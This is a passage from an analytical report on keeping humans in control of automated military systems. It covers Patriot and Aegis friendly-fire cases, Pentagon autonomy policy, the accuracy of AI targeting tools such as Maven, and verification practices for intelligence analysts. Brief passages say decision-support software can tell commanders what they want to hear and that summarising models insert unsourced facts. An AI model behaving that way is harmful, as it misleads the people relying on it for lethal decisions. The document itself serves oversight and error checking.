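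The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near its target's predicted position, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

The safeguard had worked as designed, since nothing fired until a person gave an order. But the director either did not know or had forgotten that the order would also authorise a shot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair hindsight.

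The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the change harmed no one.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas during the war, and that none did any damage. Patriot also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so friendly fire accounted for 18% of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure. Ding's figure of 25% includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot was the target.

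The board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

Because of that ratio, classification criteria that make few mistakes per flight can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where the crew has to decide. As a rough example, suppose IFF gets no reply from 1% of friendly flights. Then 410 friendly flights and nine missiles don't reply, so about 98% of the tracks that don't reply are friendly. If 1% of those 410 flights also happen to fly like a missile, about four friendly flights meet both criteria, and a track that meets both still has about a 31% chance of being friendly.

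The board recommended more operator involvement and control. More involvement alone would not have been enough, because people took part in both shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile, and in the other case a director ordered the launchers to ready. They lacked information that could have shown the computer was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

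### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire four minutes after it appeared. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry, as Ding summarises it, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously discount evidence against it. The crew had reason to expect one, because intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit the American ship USS Stark a year earlier.

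Later analysts have put more weight on the displays. Aegis showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so during a battle operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. They may also have read a falling range as a falling altitude.

A third possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A sailor who asked about 4474 would then have received the Navy aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

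Nobody has settled which explanation is right. If the track number explanation is right, the crew never saw the correct reading, so they did not ignore or distrust it. The case is still strong evidence that giving people the decision does not guarantee a good one, since the crew had four times as long as the Patriot crew and the system held accurate data.

### The Gettysburg

Much of this happened again on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the carrier group with drones and missiles hours earlier. The crew of the first jet ejected safely just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

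The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the two jets "unknown". The ship's IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The Tornado's crew in 2003 also did not know that their IFF was broken.

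The investigators did not accept the equipment as an excuse. They judged the captain's decision to shoot "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group and had not helped plan that day's mission. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have stopped the second.

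The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

### What is known about the shootdowns of 2026

Much less is publicly known about the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The report gives no official cause, so it is not known whether the identification equipment, the rules or the crews were at fault, or what mode the defences were in.

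On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary assessment, which attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. This case involves an aircraft rather than an air-defence battery, and nothing published so far links it to automation. The Pentagon has since said it will use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", so anyone searching for later reports will need the new term.

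### Ding's argument about acquisition

Ding, a political scientist, argues that the causes of a failure often go back years, to the way the military buys software, though most inquiries concentrate on the last few minutes before it. The usual method is the "waterfall", in which a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators first try the system near the end, when changing its basic design costs too much.

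Ding's best evidence concerns the altitude display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had used earlier systems at sea in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but RCA left it out. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes does not mention RCA.

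Patriot has a similar history. Operational tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in crews' training. In the 1991 war, a timing error that grew while the computer ran let a Scud through to a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

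For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with the people who used it. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

Unlike blaming the crew, Ding's argument explains why some crews faced a bad display or a known fault. It is weaker as a general theory because it compares three accidents under the old development method with one success under the new, and Ding acknowledges that Kessel Run's success covers a single mission with different stakes. Better software development also would not have delivered the Patriot battery's missing radio equipment or given the Gettysburg more time with its strike group. Despite these objections, the practical advice still holds that experienced crews should use a prototype under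 realistic stress before anyone finalizes the requirements.

### Five choices to make before a battle

**Which mode is the default.** The Army's mistake in 2003 was to use one setting for very different threats, and the Air Force's response was also one setting for everything. Hawley accepts automatic fire against a massed missile attack, which would overwhelm people. A commander can allow it for that case without allowing it for aircraft. The orders for an invented land battery might read:

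| Situation | Mode | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft nearby, no missile warning | Semi-automatic, launchers on standby | Battery commander |
| A second sensor confirms a ballistic-missile launch | Automatic against ballistic missiles only, for ten minutes | Battalion commander |
| Massed missile attack | Automatic against missiles in a named sector, until the attack ends | Battalion commander, or battery commander if cut off |
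| IFF or data link faulty | Manual identification, with fire held on possible aircraft | Any member of the crew |

An operator should have to check at least one thing that the computer did not use to classify the track, such as another unit's radar, the schedule of returning flights or a call to headquarters. Waiting can also provide evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have learned they were wrong if they had waited, so the rule should specify the latest safe moment to fire as well as the earliest permitted one. However, waiting may leave no time for a second shot.

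How sure the operator must be depends on what else the track could be. Suppose *p* is the probability that it is hostile, *M* is the average number of people who will die if it is hostile and the crew hold fire, and *F* is the number on board if it is not. Firing costs fewer lives on average only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If *M* is 20, the threshold is 9% for a jet with a crew of two and 94% for an airliner carrying 290. The silent, missile-like track in the earlier calculation had a 69% chance of being hostile, which is above the first threshold but below the second. This calculation leaves out the legal protection of civilians, and no crew could do it in a minute, but the people who write the rules can do it in advance. It shows why rules made for a war zone may be disastrous under an airline route.

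The F/A-18 was lost because an order about launchers also, in effect, authorised fire. A change that lets the system shoot should need its own command, which the receiving crew repeats back. Headquarters should be able to see every battery's current mode. Automatic mode should expire unless someone renews it, so that no crew unknowingly inherits it from an earlier shift.

The Army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and Hawley found that crews were judged ready if they passed these drills. A crew can pass by learning the sequence of buttons. Certification should instead include surprises, such as a friendly aircraft whose identification transponder (IFF) has failed, a false missile track and a failed data link. These should be mixed with simulated attacks that crews must shoot down, so that a crew cannot pass by never firing. Even then, by the rule of three, a crew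 that makes no wrong shot in 30 independent scenarios has shown only that its error rate is probably below 10%.

After 2003 the Army added incidents like these to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. In 2017 Hawley still thought that the training was too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

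Crews need to know that their equipment is working before they treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. After the Tornado's loss, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. If the check fails, the aircraft can take a protected route home, and the battery can hold fire on anything flying that route. An enemy who learns the route may exploit it, so commanders have to change it often. Anyone who suspects that a target is friendly should be able to call a ceasefire, and crews should stop firing before they investigate.

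### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it leaves the appropriate level to be decided for each weapon.

The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that those operators can readily understand. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operator intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, which broadly describes Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode.

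A requirement like this can be satisfied on paper. Hawley writes that Patriot operated for about 20 years under a similar rule requiring "positive human control", that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that officials considered the rule met if somebody was sitting at the console.

### Systems that only recommend targets

The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems that propose targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, calls this omission a critical gap and points out that the software has already narrowed the options by the time a person looks at them. An officer who must approve every strike may still be choosing from a list that nobody can check in the time allowed.

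They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. The Pentagon would then have to name a person accountable for each engagement, require careful review of every target, keep records of how the software reached its recommendations, and review the software's legality as it does for weapons. It would be easy to verify the records and the named person, but not the careful review, because an officer who hurried could still report having done one. The technical failures they list, such as software giving commanders the answers they want, come mostly from experiments, and they say only that these could plausibly occur in military use.

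There is some evidence from the field. Maven is the Pentagon's main system for finding targets in imagery. According to a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), it had learned from pictures of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until it received images from there. This is a clear case of brittleness, but the users noticed it.

Evidence that AI caused wrongful strikes in 2026 is much weaker. News organisations have reported that American forces used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, to help select targets in Iran. ARI says that these operations produced "documented targeting errors", but the source it cites is a letter in which senators demand answers about a school bombing and civilian casualties. The letter does not establish that AI proposed the target or that a person failed to check it. To attribute such a strike to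 AI, investigators would need to publish what the software recommended, what information it used and what the reviewers saw.

### A minimum time to decide

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven seconds. One of the studies it cites for this tested drivers judging traffic, not radar tracks.

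The delay would use up time a defender needs. Suppose a ship detects a missile 28 km away flying at 700 metres per second, and has to fire before the missile is within 14 km. The crew has 20 seconds, and a five-second pause uses a quarter of them. If six missiles arrive together and one operator must consider each in turn, the pauses alone take 30 seconds. The exemption is therefore necessary, but it would probably cover Patriot and Aegis, the systems whose accidents ARI uses to make its case.

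Those accidents also do little to support the number. ARI puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, but the RAF's board found it was about a minute. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes. A pause might have helped in the F/A-18 case, where the director did not expect a launch, but only if a display had shown that the system was about to fire.

A better argument for the proposal is that it would make human approval the norm and force commanders to justify exceptions. ARI also wants developers to state, before the Pentagon awards a contract, where a system has been tested, how it fails and where it should not be used. That information would have helped the Patriot crews more than an extra five seconds.

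A minimum delay is easiest to justify for a planned attack on a fixed target, where waiting usually does little harm. But five seconds is far too short to find out whether a building is a school. For strikes like these, Congress would achieve more by specifying what the operator must check and allowing as much time as the check takes.

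## Intelligence analysis: checking output when no alarm sounds

Drivers and air-defence crews usually learn of a mistake within minutes, but an intelligence analyst may learn of one years later or never. If software labels a lorry park as a missile base, there is no crash to reveal the error. The label goes into a report, other analysts cite the report, and somebody may eventually act on it.

Analysts made errors like this long before they had AI. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that the National Intelligence University, a US government college, calls "flawed analysis". Nearly all the evidence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

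One wrong item can also look like several. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a site holds missiles, or odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then arrive, each three times as likely to appear if the missiles are there as if they are not. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds, which end at 27 to 9, or a 75% chance. If all three repeat the same informant, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%. Software can also count one source several times. Larwood and colleagues point out that a system that updates its estimates may give an input more weight if it is fed that input repeatedly.

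### What the machines do and how they fail

Detectors that find objects in imagery fail when the landscape, the weather, the sensor or the object differs from what they were trained on.

Face- and voice-matching software compares a sample with stored records and returns the closest ones. The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. If the chance of a false match with any one stranger is one in a million, a search of 10 million faces returns about 10 wrong people, even when the person sought is not in the database. They are hard to rule out because the software picked them for their resemblance to that person. In tests that the US standards agency NIST published in 2019, many algorithms falsely matched faces from some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times as often as faces from others. Newer algorithms make fewer errors, but an agency still needs error rates for the people it searches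 for.

Machine translation can be fluent but wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has few ways to tell. Persian, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Software translating it into English may choose "he", and an analyst may then rule out a female suspect even though the original didn't specify the person's gender.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes deepCOM, a German text-analysis tool. A keyword search ranks documents by how often they contain the search terms, so it can return irrelevant ones. DeepCOM instead uses a language model to answer full questions, and it handles different spellings of an Arabic place name. It can also invent an answer, so it always shows its sources. A separate function tags people, places and organisations, but it sometimes puts rare names in the wrong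 category. An analyst who filters by those tags could miss documents about an obscure person without knowing it.

The tool also shortens each document to between a third and a half of its length. The researchers found that, with some settings, the summaries contained too much knowledge from the model's training data. These additions are harmful even when they are true, because the analyst will credit them to a source that never reported them, and if the model adds the same fact to three summaries, three sources will appear to agree on it.

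Forecasting is harder still. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as a shell's path, from predictions of what people will do. They report that few military models that predict human behavior have been adequately validated, and that no tool can remove the uncertainty about an enemy's intentions.

### The Air Force's missile detector

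In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition tool. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the tool did well under perfect conditions, when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. When it searched for several missiles in images from a second sensor, taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time.

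The tool, however, reported 90% confidence in its answers, a figure people sometimes mistake for its earlier accuracy. An analyst who used the confidence score to decide which detections to check would have skipped many of the wrong ones.

Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered most. The account also doesn't say how many images were used. Suitable training data is harder to get for an air force than for a carmaker, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians from every angle. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones.

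### What later testing of such tools shows

That test is now five years old, and the tool was experimental. There is more evidence on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, mostly from interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

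Maven later worked well enough in deserts. But Manson told The Wire China that its accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used it in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, it could not recognise tanks or other objects in snow. It also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after contractors retrained the algorithms on new satellite images. This retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

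Since 2023 the military has collected many images of Chinese ships. Maven's developers have shown that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a vessel with a single camera, a little ocean spray can interrupt tracking.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Neither figure includes false alarms, which matter as much as misses when targets are rare.

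The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, is more positive. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among Maven's successes, but gives no figures. The claim may be true of familiar objects in familiar places, but outsiders cannot check it because the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified. On the public evidence, retraining fixes a detector for one region, but it can fail again in the next unfamiliar one. Commanders should therefore ask for results from the place where they will use the detector.

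### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

Even a detector that meets its specifications produces mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose analysts are looking for mobile missile launchers in satellite images divided into one million tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. If the detector flags 95 of those 100 tiles and 1% of the other 999,900, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and only about one flagged tile in 106 contains a launcher.

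Engineers call the share of real targets that a detector finds its recall, and the share of its flags that are correct its precision. If *π* is the share of tiles with a target, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Here the recall is 95% and the precision is 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from one empty tile in 100 to about one in 10,500. The detector's accuracy is 99.0%, but that figure is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

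At 30 seconds a tile, analysts need 84 hours to review the flagged tiles, and they will see about one launcher an hour. When volunteers in a study by Wolfe and colleagues searched for tools that were this rare, they missed 30% of them. If the analysts miss the same share, they will confirm about 67 of the 95 launchers. If they also wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, their list will include 100 tiles without a launcher, and most of its entries will be wrong.

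Checking a different kind of evidence helps far more than looking at the same kind again. Suppose a radar satellite then examines every tile on the list, detects 95% of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 1% of the false detections.

| Stage | Launchers | False alarms | Chance that a tile contains a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
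| Confirmed by an analyst | 67 | 100 | 40% |
| Also detected by radar | 63 | 1 | 98% |

The last row assumes that the radar's errors are independent of the camera's. If the false alarms are decoys that also reflect radar as a launcher does, the radar will remove few of them.

The final list is almost entirely correct, but 37 of the 100 launchers are not on it. Analysts or the radar dropped 32 of these, and the detector never flagged the other five, which are somewhere in the 989,906 tiles that nobody will look at. Snow or camouflage that hid a launcher today will probably hide it tomorrow. Readers can also mistake missed launchers for evidence that none exist, for example when a report states that a search found no launchers in the north.

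### The case for using the tools anyway

Without the detector, analysts would need more than 8,300 hours to review all the tiles, or about a year's work for five people. In 84 hours they could review about 10,000 tiles, which would contain one launcher on average if chosen at random. Experienced analysts would choose better than chance, but they would be unlikely to find 67. NGA expects that the amount of satellite and other geographic data could triple within five to ten years, so without a machine's first pass, often nobody would look at the data at all.

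Human analysts also miss things, and those in the Maven comparison failed to identify 16% of objects. Kraus recounts that during a raid early in the project, Maven's algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In Afghanistan, an earlier data platform without AI detection combined scattered records and showed that US forces had raided the same place at least 20 times.

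Output may grow faster than analysts' capacity to check it. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. If each check takes five minutes, about 10 analysts can check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. With 5,000 targets, they would have about one minute for each. Describing to Manson what approving Maven's detections was like, one officer said, "Accept. Accept. Accept."

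### Tracing claims and counting sources

An analyst who receives a machine-written summary should first check the source of each claim that the conclusion depends on. This means opening the original document and confirming that the passage exists, supports the claim and is still current. Outdated records can be as dangerous as invented ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how US forces missed a note that one target was a school.

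Citations make checking easier but do not replace it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, mentions a system whose citations are 96% accurate. A report with 50 such citations would contain two inaccurate ones on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are accurate is 13%.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires US agencies to keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Freedberg (2025) reports that NGA now puts a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around products that no person has touched. The label specifies whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent out the result. The label prompts readers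 to ask questions, but it can't show them which claim is wrong.

Analysts should group their evidence by origin before they count it. Two newspaper articles that quote the same official count as one source, as do a satellite detection and an AI summary that mentions it.

Combined platforms make this more important. All US combatant commands use Maven, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A single map makes it quicker to compare an image with a radio intercept. But if a false detection gets onto that map, every command may see it, and their agreement is not further evidence that the detection is correct. Analysts should receive at least one line of evidence that has not passed through the shared system.

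### Checking what the machine rejected

Most review covers only the items a machine has flagged, so it can measure precision but not recall. To estimate recall, reviewers also have to look at items the machine rejected.

Checking a random sample of what a tool rejected works well for documents. Suppose a search tool sorts 10,000 messages and returns 1,000, of which 700 are relevant. An analyst reads 300 of the 9,000 rejected messages, chosen at random, and finds six relevant ones, or 2%. This suggests that the tool missed about 180 relevant messages, so its recall is about 80% (700 out of 880). With a sample this small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 70 to 390, and recall anywhere from 64% to 91%. Lawyers who use software to search documents for a court case call this kind of check an elusion test.

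For very rare targets, a random sample is almost useless. If an analyst checks 3,000 rejected tiles and finds no launcher, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 990 missed launchers, ten times as many as exist. The analyst would have to check 45% of the rejected tiles to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five missed launchers. It makes more sense to concentrate on tiles where a miss is likely, such as those showing snow or tree cover, and tiles where other evidence suggests a launcher, such as those showing roads around a known missile base.

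Agencies can also insert items with known answers. They have to add these before the detector runs if they want to measure the detector as well as the analysts. Suppose a team adds 100 images of known launchers to the incoming stream, the detector flags 80 of them, and analysts confirm 60 of those. The detector's recall on these images is 80%, the analysts confirmed 75% of the flagged images, and the whole process found 60% of the launcher images. If most of the detector's 20 misses were in snow, the team knows to check snowy images more closely.

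The inserted images should include some from new sensors, angles and seasons. Such a set would have revealed the Air Force tool's weakness before anyone relied on it. Directive 505 requires agencies to test for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals they choose. Inserting items is a practical way to do this.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

After inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a 2004 law requiring standards for intelligence analysis (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2024). The standards are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2015). An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, preferably without mixing them.

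| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the launcher example, a flagged tile has a 0.9% chance of containing a launcher, which is below the bottom of the scale. Even after an analyst confirms the tile, the chance is 40%, which is still "unlikely" on that scale.

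The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A detector's score is neither of these. An analyst who turned the Air Force tool's 90% into "very likely" would have been badly wrong, because the tool was right only about a quarter of the time on those images. The score becomes a likelihood only after somebody has checked it against results in similar conditions. A sound statement might read:

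> The vehicle is likely a mobile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one image and nobody has tested the detector on snow. A radar image showing no launch tube would change our assessment.

The scale is useful only if the analysts' estimates are good. When outcomes become known, an agency should check whether the events its analysts called "likely" happened 55% to 80% of the time.

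### Recording disagreement

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Averaging can hide such differences. If one analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20% and another at 80%, a report of "roughly even chance" represents neither view and hides the source of their disagreement, which may be a single image.

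The same applies when a person disagrees with a machine. Directive 505 makes staff responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and entitles them to challenge or reject the AI's findings. A useful record would contain the analyst's judgment before seeing the output, the output, the final judgment and the reason for any change. When the facts become known months later, supervisors can check whether the analyst was right to defer to the machine.

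### What studies of analysts have found

Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without the AI system deepCOM. Participants had to brief a military leader on the April 2017 poison-gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were unrelated. Under time pressure, the participants with AI wrote better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The participants with AI were no more confident in their sources than those without it.

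This is encouraging, but the study was small, and one of its four authors worked for an AI company, Aleph Alpha. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for the obvious keywords could not separate useful articles from useless ones. The researchers also warn that AI has limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory, as much intelligence is.

Financial analysts are a useful comparison because company results soon show whether their forecasts were right. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied what happened when the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more sources, covered 34% more topics and used 25% more advanced methods, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Xue, Zhang and Zhu attribute this to the difficulty of combining a broader mix of information, especially under a heavy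 workload.

The two results may differ because the participants in the Syria experiment had to find answers in a fixed set of documents, while the financial analysts had to predict something that no document contained. The second finding is a warning to intelligence agencies because a reviewer who graded those analysts on their sources and methods would have concluded that AI had improved their work.

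Users' opinions of a tool are also weak evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed cybersecurity analysts who worked with an AI assistant. The researchers point out that the analysts could not independently judge the assistant's accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI leads to better decisions. The 2026 review of open-source intelligence found no paper that measured this. It reports that language models can draft usable text for sorting and searching, but that in one evaluation no model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions such as who was behind a cyberattack.

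More capable models may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reaching a correct conclusion is a different ability from keeping to it when someone frames the analysis differently, and that the most capable models may be less stable. Analysts can test this easily by asking for evidence that a site is active and then, in a new session, evidence that it is abandoned. If the model concludes whatever each question suggests, analysts should give its conclusion little weight.

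Training can help analysts with at least one task, telling real images from AI-generated ones. *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts discrimination*, by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, reports that US government analysts got better at this after a brief course tested in 2024. Earlier training had helped people spot fakes without making them better at recognising real pictures, which matters because analysts lose evidence when they reject a genuine photograph.

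### Lost skill and groupthink

Analysts who let a machine read for them may lose the ability to check its output. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, accepts that summaries save time but warns that AI can become a crutch. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a 2026 study suggesting that relying on AI could make people worse at detecting fake news. That fits the fall in detection among Polish endoscopists, but nobody has published a similar study that follows intelligence analysts over several years.

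Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), warns that language models favour orderly, step-by-step reasoning, which may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them notice rare exceptions. Dehghani also says that text from these models "washes away signals about who the author is", which analysts need to judge a source. The point about authorship is stronger, because intuition also misleads analysts, which is one reason the standards require them to explain their reasoning.

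Some loss of skill is acceptable. An agency can manage with few analysts who can still count tanks quickly by eye, as long as enough analysts can tell when a detector has miscounted. It should decide which skills analysts need to check AI output and have them practise those skills on real cases without AI.

Groupthink is the tendency of a group to settle on one view and stop questioning it, as the agencies that wrote the Iraq estimate did without AI. A language model can help by suggesting explanations the group has not considered. But if every team asks the same model, they may all receive the same suggestions and the same errors.

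Suppose three analysts each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three follow one model that is wrong 20% of the time, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will look as convincing as if they had worked independently. Using different models helps less than it might seem to, because developers train them on much of the same text.

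An agency can measure the effect with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could give the same 40 cases to teams without AI, teams that share one model and teams that use different models, then record how often each team is wrong and how often several teams make the same mistake. If the teams with a shared model are more accurate but tend to make the same mistakes, the agency can keep the model and have one team reach its conclusion without it before the other teams compare theirs.

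## Recording failures in service and restricting the system

Tests before release cover the conditions that testers anticipated, but customers soon meet others. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles. A company that tests its cars for a million miles has about a 90% chance of never meeting it, while customers who together drive 50 million miles a month will meet it about five times a month. Software updates also change which situations cause failures, and a driver who watched the road closely in the first week may be reading messages by the third month.

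Testing therefore has to continue for as long as people use the system. The maker has to record enough data to reconstruct an event, find out that the event happened, classify its cause and look for similar cases. It then has to restrict or repair the system, test it again and tell users what has changed. Automated driving in the United States is the best-documented example, and most of the problems there start with recording events and finding out that they happened.

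### What US makers have to report

NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. Makers of Level 2 cars must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash did at least one of the following:

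- killed someone
- sent someone to hospital
- involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- set off an airbag in any of the vehicles

For Level 3 to 5 vehicles, a crash also counts if a vehicle needed towing, and makers must file monthly reports on many minor crashes. NTSB also lists towing as a criterion for Level 2, but the order limits it to Levels 3 to 5.

The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. It also includes crashes unrelated to the automation, so a report under the order is not a finding of fault.

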